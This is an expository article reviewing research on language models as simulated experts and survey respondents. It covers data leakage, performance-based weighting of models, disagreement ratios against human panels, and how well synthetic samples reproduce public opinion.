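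Rewording the question hardly helped. Errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, different wordings and the two companies' models. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, and averaging 60 answers to 20 different wordings did not fix the error either. Treating the answers as independent made matters worse, because it narrowed the combined distribution around the same wrong value.

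Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to give the effect of each feature on its own, when Zou and Liu wanted its effect with the other features held fixed. Larger houses usually have more bathrooms, so the effect of size alone includes some of the effect of bathrooms. A human statistician could ask an expert which effect they meant. Asking the models more explicitly for the effect Zou and Liu wanted did not solve the problem.

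Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to choose 18 other problems and gave each prediction method 20 observations. Compared with the best standard prior, which starts by assuming that no feature has an effect, the language model's prior improved predictions on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made them worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four failures involved artificial data with misleading descriptions, but the losses were still much larger than the gains, so an organiser should let the data determine how much weight the model's prior gets. Zou and Liu did this by mixing it with a standard prior, and the result was never more than 7.5% worse than the best available choice.

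### Detecting leakage

Leakage improves a model's answers to seed questions but not to the target questions, which nobody has answered yet. This makes the panel look better calibrated than it is. If the organiser weights models by their seed-question scores, the model that has memorised the most answers may get the most weight.

The best protection against memorisation is to test the model on answers that did not exist when its training ended. Zou and Liu used New York house sales from May and June 2026, and the model's prior still reduced the prediction error by 5.8% with 20 observations. The model could not have memorised those sales. It could have learned from older sales how size and location affect prices, but that is legitimate knowledge that human experts also use.

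The answer to a question about a date after a model's training ended may have been known before the training ended. One of Qin and Andriushchenko's sample questions is how many deaths officials had confirmed by October 2025 in the June crash of Air India Flight 171. Newspapers reported the final figure of 260 within weeks of the crash. Another is about a climate finance commitment for 2035 that governments had agreed in November 2024. Qin and Andriushchenko chose models whose training ended before September 2025 and took their background articles from January to August, but neither precaution rules out questions like these. The organiser has to check when the answer first became known, as well as when the question officially closes.

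When only older questions are available, the organiser can look for signs of memorisation:

- **Recognition.** Selby and colleagues showed models a single row of data without column names and asked which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 identified 6 of 11 datasets, and Llama 2 identified 2. A correct answer is strong evidence of leakage, but a wrong one doesn't rule it out.
- **Hidden names.** When Zou and Liu removed the names of the features, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same uninformative prior every time. Its useful answers therefore depended on the names, but this could reflect either understanding or memory.
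- **Swapped descriptions.** Zou and Liu attached the descriptions of the New York housing data to the wrong columns and gave the columns neutral names. The answers followed the descriptions in all 20 trials, so the model was not just repeating numbers it associated with each column.
- **New problems.** Zou and Liu also created three problems from engineering and economics formulas, with answers that had never appeared anywhere. The model correctly judged which features mattered and in which direction, but its estimates of the size of the effects were less accurate.

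The last result is encouraging for reasoning but less so for elicitation, because an organiser usually knows an effect's direction and needs a panel to estimate its size.

### Weighting models by their scores

If some models are better calibrated than others, it makes sense to give those models more weight. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried this with seven models on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. Each model gave a probability for every option. Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions to set the weights, and tested the result on the rest.

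Zheng and Zhang call their method Cooke weighting, but it doesn't use Cooke's calibration and informativeness scores. They average the logarithm of the probability a model gave each correct answer, and make the model's weight proportional to the exponential of that average. A model that puts high probability on a wrong option therefore loses a lot of weight. Each model gets a separate weight for each subject, and no model's weight falls to zero.

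They report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash received the most weight on MMLU, but the method concentrates weight only moderately. Applying the formula to the models' overall MMLU-Pro scores gives about 24% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% to Gemini 3 Flash and 8% to the weakest model, Qwen 3.5 35B, compared with 14% each under equal weighting. In Cooke's method, a single expert often receives all the weight.

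On MMLU-Pro, the weighted panel was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for an equally weighted panel and 88.0% for the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the weighted panel made fewer confident mistakes. It gave a wrong answer more than 70% probability on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The weights helped most when Zheng and Zhang added corrupted panellists. In one test, the panel combined three real models with five artificial ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, equal weighting was right 67.4% of the time, a majority vote 71.6% and the weighted panel 88.9%. Weighting is a useful safeguard against a broken or manipulated panellist, but it can't remove an error that all the panellists share. The test was also favourable to weighting, because the corrupted panellists made the same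 kind of mistake on the seed questions as on the target questions.

It is also unclear how well these results carry over to expert elicitation. A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it. An expert estimating a river's peak flow has no list of options and can be wrong by any amount. MMLU's answers have been public since at least 2021, so some of the models may have memorised them. An organiser who wants to weight models on numerical estimates should use numerical seed questions and hold some back to test whether the weights help.

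### Value judgements have no seed questions

None of these tests can score a value judgement such as a disability weight, because no outcome can show it to be right or wrong. An organiser could ask a panel to predict the average weight in a forthcoming public survey, and score that prediction. But a good score would not show that the public's weight is the right one to use.

Good scores on factual questions don't help with this either. A panel could be perfectly calibrated about how often a dike will fail and how many people would die, and still weigh those deaths against the cost of a stronger dike in a way the people living behind the dike would reject.

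## Whether simulated professionals disagree as much as real ones

Seed questions can't test a value judgement, but an organiser can compare the disagreement within a simulated panel to the disagreement within a human panel on any question both have answered, even if it has no true answer. Researchers have done this for economic forecasters, chief financial officers and security analysts, and the simulated professionals usually agreed with each other more than the real ones did.

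### Computing the disagreement ratio

An organiser usually computes the disagreement ratio by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers to the same question. Suppose four human experts put the chance of a failure at 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%, and four simulated experts put it at 25%, 30%, 30% and 35%. The standard deviations are 18.3 and 4.1 percentage points, so the ratio is 4.1/18.3, or 0.22.

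Both panels average 30%, but one of the human experts thinks a failure is five times as likely as another does, and the simulated answers don't show this disagreement. A decision-maker who saw only the simulated answers would wrongly conclude that experts broadly agree. Comparing the averages wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a simulated panel whose members all answered 30% would match the human average just as well.

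Some studies report variances, which make the gap look larger because they are squared standard deviations. The simulated philosophers mentioned earlier had 28% to 56% of the real philosophers' variance, equivalent to a disagreement ratio of 0.53 to 0.75.

The organiser should compute the ratio separately for each question before averaging. If every panellist forecasts 2% inflation for one year and 8% for the next, nobody disagrees, but the forecasts pooled across both years have a wide spread. Reporting different types of question separately also helps. In the ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the human experts varied much more on counts and sums of money than on probabilities. Their disagreement about those quantities also grew as the AI system in the question became more capable.

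Small panels make the ratio unreliable. If two panels of six come from the same population and the answers follow a normal distribution, the ratio will fall between about 0.45 and 2.25 90% of the time. With 50 people in each panel, the range shrinks to about 0.8 to 1.3. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) deals with this by using the same ratio between two human samples as the benchmark, which is good practice whenever there are enough people to split.

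### A panel of 2,368 with almost no disagreement

*Prompting for Policy*, by Giulia Iadisernia and Carolina Camassa of Italy's central bank, is a clear example of false consensus. Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks a panel of professional forecasters to predict inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. About 56 forecasters answered in a typical round. Iadisernia and Camassa had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds, from 2013 to 2025, as 2,368 invented economists.

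The personas came from a public collection of about 370 million descriptions, filtered to keep only those that dealt with the euro area and monetary policy in a neutral tone. Each prompt combined one persona with the latest economic data, the central bank's most recent press statement and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round.

The median simulated forecast was about as accurate as the median human one. Up to 2023, the average error for current-year inflation was 0.20 percentage points for the simulated panel and 0.19 for the human panel. For the following year's inflation, the errors were 0.95 and 1.00. In the six rounds after the model's training data ended, each panel was more accurate than the other on some forecasts.

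The two panels' spreads were very different. These are the standard deviations in a typical round, in percentage points:

| Forecast | Simulated panel | Human panel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.18 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 | 0.04 |
| Growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.22 |
| Growth, long term | 0.018 | 0.300 | 0.06 |
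| Unemployment, current year | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 | 0.04 |

For most forecasts, at least half of the 2,368 personas typically gave exactly the same figure. Human forecasters disagreed more about the long term than about the current year, as one would expect, but the personas disagreed less about the long term.

Close agreement among the personas did not mean their forecasts were accurate. Their median forecast of next year's inflation was wrong by more than 20 times the standard deviation of the personas' forecasts. The human panel's spread also understated its error, but the error was only about four times the spread.

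The design encouraged agreement. The previous median gave all the personas the same starting point, and the filter for neutral descriptions removed economists with strong opinions, such as one who was optimistic about American growth. But real forecasters can also look up the previous median, and they still disagree.

Iadisernia and Camassa also ran 100 forecasts per round without any persona. The average error differed from that of the forecasts with personas by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An organiser who repeats this test should compare the spread of the forecasts as well as their accuracy, to see whether the personas add any disagreement.

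### Personas built from real forecasters

More realistic personas might disagree more. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, using the American counterpart of the European survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes individual forecasts anonymously but thanks most participants by name. Hansen and colleagues looked these people up and recorded their education, job, employer, country of origin and media presence. GPT-4o mini then answered as each of them for the quarters from 1999 to 2023, with current data and the previous median forecasts in the prompt.

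Iadisernia and Camassa say their result partly contrasts with this study, because accuracy fell when Hansen and colleagues removed the personal details, but the drop was slight. For forecasts four quarters ahead, errors rose for 16 of the 22 variables, mostly by 10% or less, and only three of the increases were statistically significant.

Also removing the current data and the previous medians reduced accuracy far more. The error for real GDP became 1.5 times as large four quarters ahead and 7.6 times as large for the current quarter. The two studies agree that biographies add little accuracy. They also show that much of the simulated American panel's accuracy came from the human panel's earlier forecasts.

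It is less clear whether the American personas disagreed as much as the real forecasters. Hansen and colleagues say their simulated panel reproduced the spread of the human one. But Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, looked at the same published distributions and judged the simulated forecasts visibly more concentrated in most cases.

The standard deviations that Hansen and colleagues report can't show whether simulated forecasters disagree as much as real ones, because they pool 25 years of forecasts. American unemployment ranged from 3.4% to 14.7% in that period, so personas who agreed perfectly every quarter would still have had a large pooled spread. A few absurd answers can also inflate a standard deviation. For new housing starts, the standard deviation of the simulated forecasts was about 58 higher than that of the human ones, although the true value never exceeded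 2.11 and the two groups had the same median forecast for one quarter ahead. Some of the simulated answers were probably in the wrong unit. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, would have excluded them.

### What past answers add

Graham and colleagues avoided the pooling problem by calculating the ratio quarter by quarter. They could also match each simulated answer to a particular person. Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve Banks regularly survey American chief financial officers (CFOs), asking them, among other things, to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The study tested how well a model predicted each CFO's answer, since there is no true level of optimism to score the answers against.

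Graham and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer as the CFO behind each of 6,075 survey responses from public companies, covering 93 quarters between 2002 and 2025. The prompt described the company and told the model to use only information from before the survey date, including when it searched the web. If the CFO had answered in the previous three years, the prompt also included up to 12 of those answers, along with the model's earlier forecasts for that person. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the results. The model could not have memorised the CFOs' answers, because the survey never publishes them individually and Duke's contract keeps them out of the training data.

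The simulated CFOs had an average optimism of 57, close to the real CFOs' 60. Within a quarter, their answers had a standard deviation of 12.3, compared with 16.5 for the real ones, and the disagreement ratio averaged 0.75. (Pooling all the quarters would have given a flattering 0.92, because the simulated panel's average moved more from quarter to quarter than the real one's did.)

The ratio averaged 0.75, but it was 0.26 for CFOs answering the survey for the first time and 0.90 for those whose past answers were in the prompt.

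Past answers were also the best predictor of what each person would say. Graham and colleagues took 3,594 of the responses and repeated the simulation with parts of the prompt removed. The company profile alone explained about 10% of the variation in the real answers, as did web search alone and the two together. Past answers alone explained 31%, and the full prompt explained 38%. An open-weight model, Gemma 4, did almost as well as GPT-5.4 on the full set of responses without web search, so the result doesn't depend on a single model.

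The realistic spread therefore came from data about the people being simulated. Some of this is mechanical, because copying each person's last answer would give a ratio of about 1 without a language model. The prompt also included an instruction to treat past answers as a strong guide to how that person uses the scale.

However, GPT-5.4's forecasts still helped to predict the real answers after Graham and colleagues allowed for what the same person had said in the previous quarter, so the model did more than copy. In another test, they allowed for each company's usual optimism and the general mood in each quarter. A forecast 10 points higher then went with a real answer about 2.8 points higher, which suggests a modest ability to tell when a particular CFO has become more or less optimistic than usual.

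Matching answers to individuals matters because a good ratio doesn't show that the right people disagree. Shuffling the simulated answers among the CFOs would leave the ratio unchanged. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that some simulations kept 60% to 75% of the human variance but were worse at reproducing which respondents gave similar answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a question where one model's answers closely followed a single field in the persona and had almost no relation to the real respondents' answers.

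Simulation with past answers suits a survey that repeatedly asks the same people the same question. For example, it could estimate what regular respondents would have said in a round they missed. Expert panels usually answer a new question once, so there are no past answers to supply, and the first-time ratio of 0.26 is the more relevant warning. An organiser could first ask the experts related questions and put those answers in the prompt, but Graham and colleagues tested only past answers to the same question. They also expect the predictions to get worse if the human surveys stop, because the model would have no new answers to use.

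### Narrow panels that disagree with each other

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested simulated experts in a field where real ones are hard to recruit. They surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, about their use of AI. Six older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, then answered as those six people, ten times each. The prompts included background such as each person's role and industry.

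When a model simulated the same expert more than once, its answers overlapped only partly. Different models rarely agreed with each other, and none closely matched the real experts.

The answers were much more stable when Giarimpampa and colleagues asked the models how a whole group of practitioners would split between the options. Repeated runs gave almost identical percentages, but most models' percentages were far from those published in a study of 20 practitioners. The models' answers also didn't match changes in an annual industry survey between 2017 and 2025. An organiser who got the same result from repeated simulations could easily mistake this stability for accuracy.

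Giarimpampa and colleagues report that the models rarely agreed and that simulation reduced the variance of the answers. The agreement is between models, while the variance is among the experts simulated by one model. Each model has its own typical answer, which the personas barely change, so answers can vary little within a model and still differ between models. Suppose two models simulate the same six experts rating the difficulty of a task. One model gives 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the other gives 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. The ratings vary little within each panel, but the models give the same rating for only one of the six experts.

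In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), 32 simulated workers filled in a workplace questionnaire three times on each of two models. When the same worker repeated the questionnaire, the answers differed by an average of 0.19 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 0.47 on GPT-4o mini. Between the two models, the difference was 0.75 points. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore systematic, so running the same model again won't reveal it.

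Mixing models would widen a simulated panel's spread, but the extra spread may be unrelated to what experts disagree about. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared seven models' ratings of companies' earnings calls. Financial analysts didn't disagree more after the calls that divided the models, and investors' trading showed no sign of greater disagreement either. If the models had disagreed because those calls were ambiguous, the analysts should have disagreed more too.

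Varying the prompt given to one model works somewhat better. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), experts and models judged which values people expressed in interviews. A Qwen model matched the experts' uncertainty best. Its answers tended to vary on the same values the experts disagreed about, but the correlation was only 0.46.

The security survey is weak evidence about the size of any of these effects. Six experts give only 15 pairs to compare, and each expert is in five of them, so one unusual person can greatly change the measured level of human agreement. The finding of reduced variance also rests largely on Giarimpampa and colleagues' own reading of the answers. Some questions were about the expert's workplace, such as how far it had automated its work. A model can't know this from a job title and an industry, so its poor agreement with the real experts is unsurprising.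 Better models might not improve on such questions, though they could on questions that call for general expertise.

### How much human disagreement is noise

A defender of simulated panels could reply that some human disagreement isn't worth reproducing. People misread questions, round their answers and say different things on different days. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) sets out the standard way to describe this in survey research:

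X = T + E,

where X is the answer a person gives, T is the person's underlying view and E is random error. If the errors are unrelated to the views, the variance of the answers is the variance of T plus the variance of E. A simulated panel that reproduced the underlying views without the errors would have a disagreement ratio below 1, and it might be more useful than the human panel.

Noise in the human answers could explain a ratio of 0.75, but not the lowest ones. If noise accounts for the whole gap, the square of the ratio is the share of the human variance that is real. A ratio of 0.75 would mean 56% of the variance is real and 44% is noise, which is plausible. The first-time CFOs' ratio of 0.26 would mean 93% is noise, and the European ratio of 0.18 for current-year inflation would mean 97% is.

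The CFOs' past answers alone explained 31% of the variation in their later ones, so that variation can't all be noise. Changes in the general mood from quarter to quarter could account for at most about half of that 31%. Unless first-time respondents are far more erratic than the others, most of the disagreement among them that the simulation lacks must be real rather than noise.

Patton and Timmermann (2010) found that forecasters disagree about growth and inflation more because they hold different prior beliefs or models of the economy than because they have different information. In the European replication, every persona had the same data and ran on the same language model, which would help explain why so little disagreement remained.

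An organiser can measure the noise by asking the same experts the same questions twice. The second round should come late enough that they have forgotten their exact answers, but before any new evidence appears, and they should not see each other's answers in between. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each expert, subtract the first answer from the second. Divide the standard deviation of these differences by √2 to get the standard deviation of the noise in a single answer. The division is needed because each difference contains the noise from two answers.
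2. Square this figure and subtract it from the variance of the experts' answers in one round. The square root of the result is the standard deviation of their real differences.
3. Do the same for the simulated panel, using repeated runs of each persona, and divide its result by the human one.

Suppose the experts' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the differences between their answers in two rounds have a standard deviation of 17. The noise then has a standard deviation of 17/√2, or about 12 points, and the real differences between experts have a standard deviation of √(400 − 144), or 16. If the simulated panel's standard deviation is 8 after the same correction, the ratio of its standard deviation to the experts' rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Noise explains some of the gap in this example, but the simulated panel still shows only half of the experts' real disagreement.

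The correction on the simulated side may be small. In Graham and colleagues' study, three runs of the same prompt had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. *Plausible but Not Valid* had 31 models answer one question 20 times as each of 30 real people. A typical model's answers for the same person had a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.83 between the real people. One model's average answer was 1.99, close to the human average of 2.07, but when its repeated answers for each person were averaged, the standard deviation between its simulated people was only 0.07.

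Asking experts the same question twice can't show whether they hold different opinions or just use the scale differently. One CFO may always answer around 70 and another around 55, even though they expect the same economy. To check for this, the organiser can have all the experts rate the same hypothetical situation, such as an economy with 2% growth and 5% unemployment. If these ratings differ as much as the answers to the main question, much of the apparent disagreement may be about what the numbers mean.

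## What surveys of the public show about simulated respondents

Most expert panels are too small to show whether simulated respondents hold the same combinations of opinions as real people. If 12 experts answer two unrelated questions, chance will produce a correlation stronger than 0.58, positive or negative, about one time in 20. With 2,000 respondents, that threshold falls to 0.04. Surveys of the public have thousands of respondents and many questions about attitudes, so they allow much finer tests of simulated disagreement.

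Researchers can compare simulated and real respondents at four levels: the average answer to each question, the distribution of answers, the answers of particular individuals, and the correlation structure, meaning which answers go together across people. A simulation that does well at one level often fails at the next.

### From GPT-3 to Pew's experiment

Early results were encouraging. For *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and had it predict their votes. They called the simulated respondents a silicon sample. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, the predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94 in three elections, and the links between different answers were also close to the real ones. However, the descriptions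 included party and ideology, which make an American's vote fairly easy to guess.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) measured how far models' distributions of answers were from Americans' on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that ChatGPT's average answers were close to the human averages but varied too little. They also calculated how strongly characteristics such as age predicted answers, and 48% of these estimates differed significantly between simulated and human respondents. The same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

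In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, an experiment Pew published on 30 September 2026, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether digital twins, simulated respondents that each represent a particular real person, could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. They concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Other chapters cover topical questions, factual knowledge and the effect of changing the AI model.

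Pew Research Center isn't neutral about simulated respondents, since it polls only real people. On a question-and-answer page from May 2026, it called asking real people about their views a core philosophical point of polling. But researchers who don't run polls professionally have found similar problems.

### Averages

Simulated averages are most accurate on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, tried to build the best simulation it could. In its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulated approval rating of President Trump was within 2.1 percentage points of the human one, but the error reached 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A likely reason is that models were trained on many published polls about presidential approval and few or none about obscure topics. If so, simulations are less accurate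 on topics with little existing polling, where they would be most useful.

Election results show how accurate a simulated survey was. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated surveys with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties, calculated with extra weight on large misses, was 8.3 points for the simulated surveys and 6.4 for the polling averages. This is only modest evidence that polls are better, because the sample of races was small and the polling averages were also fairly inaccurate.

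The choice of model can matter much more than that. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, also for Verasight, found average errors ranging from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, showed that just a few defensible choices about how to set up a simulation can dramatically change how well it matches human data. An organiser who tries many set-ups should therefore report accuracy on questions that were not used to choose between them, as when setting weights for experts.

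*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) is the most thorough comparison across the different levels, and it rescores simulations from four public datasets. In one of these, the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 answered as 1,728 real people, using detailed records of their earlier survey answers. On 133 questions, the correlation between the simulated and human averages was 0.77, and the averages differed by 8.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulated averages are accurate enough to tell which questions will get high or low answers, but too imprecise for a decision that depends on a few points, unless the organiser can correct them with some human data.

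### Distributions of answers

In three of the four datasets, the simulated answers varied too little, with a disagreement ratio between 0.49 and 0.63 for a typical question. Their distributions also had the wrong shape. To test this, Ahn and colleagues adjusted the human answers to match the simulated average and spread. The adjusted answers still resembled the original human distributions much more closely than the simulated answers did, so widening the spread of the simulated answers would not be enough to fix them.

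The exception was the GPT-3 data from Argyle and colleagues, which had a ratio of 0.99 but covered only four questions about political attitudes.

Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on human survey answers can widen the distribution, but a wider distribution doesn't guarantee more accurate averages. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on earlier answers from the Megastudy's participants raised the disagreement ratio from 0.63 to 0.93. But the average error in the simulated averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points, and their correlation with the human averages fell from 0.77 to 0.59.

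### Individuals

If most people answer a question in a similar way, a model can predict individuals quite accurately without knowing anything about them. Ahn and colleagues therefore compared each simulation with a simple rule that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The rule was more accurate in all four datasets.

| Dataset | Base model | Disagreement ratio | Accuracy of the simulation | Accuracy of the simple rule | Differences between people explained |
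| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.58 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

(The datasets use different accuracy measures, all out of 100, so the scores are comparable only within a row.)

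The simple rule shows that a high accuracy score is not evidence that a model can tell people apart. It isn't a practical alternative, because an organiser who already has the average human answer may not need a simulation. The last column of the table is a better measure because it removes each question's average and shows how much of the remaining variation between people the simulation explains.

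The personas did give the simulations some information about individuals, but very little. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's simulated answers to someone else in the same study, the share explained in the Megastudy fell from 4.4% to almost zero.

Some of the unexplained variation is noise, which can be estimated from the Twin-2K-500 dataset because 2,058 people answered some of its questions again about four weeks later. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation between people was stable. A perfect simulation could therefore have explained 61% of the variation, while GPT-4.1 mini explained 5.3%.

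Most of the stable variation was specific to the question. Only 6 of the 61 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers than others on all questions. The other 55 came from particular combinations of views, such as supporting higher taxes more than most people do but gun control less. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the simulation recovered about 10%. Most of the CFO simulations' accuracy likewise came from past answers to the same question.

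More detailed personas helped only slightly. In the Megastudy, the share of variation explained was 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1.

The records contained more information than the language models used. A standard statistical model given the same records explained 9.0% of the variation in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question. A language model's persona was most useful when closely related to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the simulation explained 13.4 percentage points of the variation through question-specific views, compared with 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside that task.

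Fine-tuning did not solve the problem here either. In the Megastudy, it reduced the explained question-specific variation from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, though it brought the overall spread closer to that of human respondents. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation in the studies it had trained on but only 0.7% in other studies, where an ordinary GPT-4o mini explained 1.8%.

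### What the 85% figure means

The best-known evidence for simulating individuals comes from Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They used interviews of up to two hours to build a simulated version of each of about 1,000 people. These agents then answered the General Social Survey, a large survey of American attitudes. According to Ahn and colleagues, the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as those people did themselves two weeks later.

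The 85% is therefore a ratio of two accuracy rates. If people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, an agent with a score of 85% would get 0.85 × 80%, or 68%, of the answers right.

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, but the score still rewards guessing common answers. If 70% of people give the most common answer to a typical question, always guessing that answer would be right 70% of the time. With the same 80% consistency, the score would be 70/80, or 87.5%, without any interviews.

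This problem has occurred in practice. Toubia and colleagues (2025), who created Twin-2K-500, scored their digital twins in a similar way. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that evaluation, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%.

Ahn and colleagues did not rescore the interview-based agents, so we can't assume that those agents capture as little about individuals as the twins did. A two-hour interview may well cover the attitudes a later survey measures, and simulations did much better when the persona was related to the question. The interviews are still the strongest case that models can simulate individuals accurately. To find out how strong that case is, someone would have to subtract the average answer to each question and measure how much of the remaining variation the agents explain.

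An agent that predicts individual answers well may still get wrong how those answers relate to each other. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) report in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that Park and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and left it to future work.

### Which opinions go together

A decision often depends on how many people hold two views at once. Suppose 60% of residents support a new flood barrier and 60% support the tax that would pay for it. Support for the whole plan could be anywhere from 20%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if they are the same people. A simulation could therefore get both 60% figures right and still greatly misestimate support for the plan.

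Kumagae and Kaneko tested this with 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They had six language models simulate respondents with particular demographic characteristics, then calculated how well these covered the real ones:

1. For each real person, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar set of 100 answers and measured how different the two sets were.
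2. They took the distance that 95% of real people fell below, which shows how well the simulation covers people with less common combinations of views.
3. They divided this by the same distance calculated between real people.

A second sample of real people scores about 1, and higher scores are worse.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
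| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that includes correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the real distribution | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six after correcting each question's distribution | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

The third row contains random answers with no links between them, and it covered the real respondents better than any of the language models, partly because the random answers had the right distribution for each question. After Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' distributions too, the models did better than the random answers but still worse than the statistical model. Both comparisons give the statistical methods an advantage, because those methods had access to the same people's answers. The comparison with a second human sample doesn't have that problem,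 and the language models clearly failed it.

The models failed in different ways. Some, including Llama 3.3 70B, produced mostly typical respondents and missed the unusual ones. Others, including GPT-5.4 nano, produced combinations of answers on the election survey that were unlike those of any real person. Using a stronger model usually helped, as did including all of a simulated respondent's previous answers in the prompt instead of at most three. But no language model did as well as the statistical model in any test.

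Adding simulated respondents improved the scores only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. Kumagae and Kaneko extrapolate from this trend to estimate that reaching a score of 1 would take at least 500,000.

Some published measures of correlation structure can't detect this failure. One common score compares how average answers rise and fall together across demographic groups. Kumagae and Kaneko proved that shuffling the answers to each question among the people in a group destroys the links between each person's views but leaves this score unchanged. On the World Values Survey, the random answers scored 0.994, while comparing one half of the real respondents with the other gave 0.995. It therefore matters whether a claim about correlations concerns individuals or group averages.

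### Too little disagreement within groups, too much between them

Pew's finding that simulations exaggerate group differences may seem to conflict with the evidence that they show too little disagreement. In fact, both can happen in the same simulation. Suppose two equally large groups answer yes or no to a proposal:

| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support in group A | 60% | 90% |
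| Support in group B | 40% | 10% |
| Overall support | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within the groups | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Variance between the groups | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The real groups differ by 20 percentage points and the simulated groups by 80, while most of the disagreement within each simulated group has disappeared. Overall support and total variance match the real sample exactly, so the disagreement ratio for the whole sample is 1. An organiser would have to calculate the ratio within each group to notice the problem.

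This pattern can arise if a model gives each persona the most common answer among similar people. If 60% of group A would say yes, nearly all simulated members of group A will say yes. If support is 70% in one group and 60% in another, nearly all simulated respondents in both groups will say yes, and the 10-point gap will almost vanish. This would also explain why some simulated answers look nearly unanimous. Stereotypes in the training data could have similar effects, and the survey results alone don't show which explanation matters more.

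The direction of the distortion varies by topic. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada on subjects including health, employment, crime and politics. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and reduced them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about access to services and other everyday experiences, they removed real differences altogether.

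Overall, the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for disadvantaged people, such as those with low incomes, less education or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Errors for small groups can be very large, and reached 30 percentage points in Verasight's attempt to build the best possible simulation.

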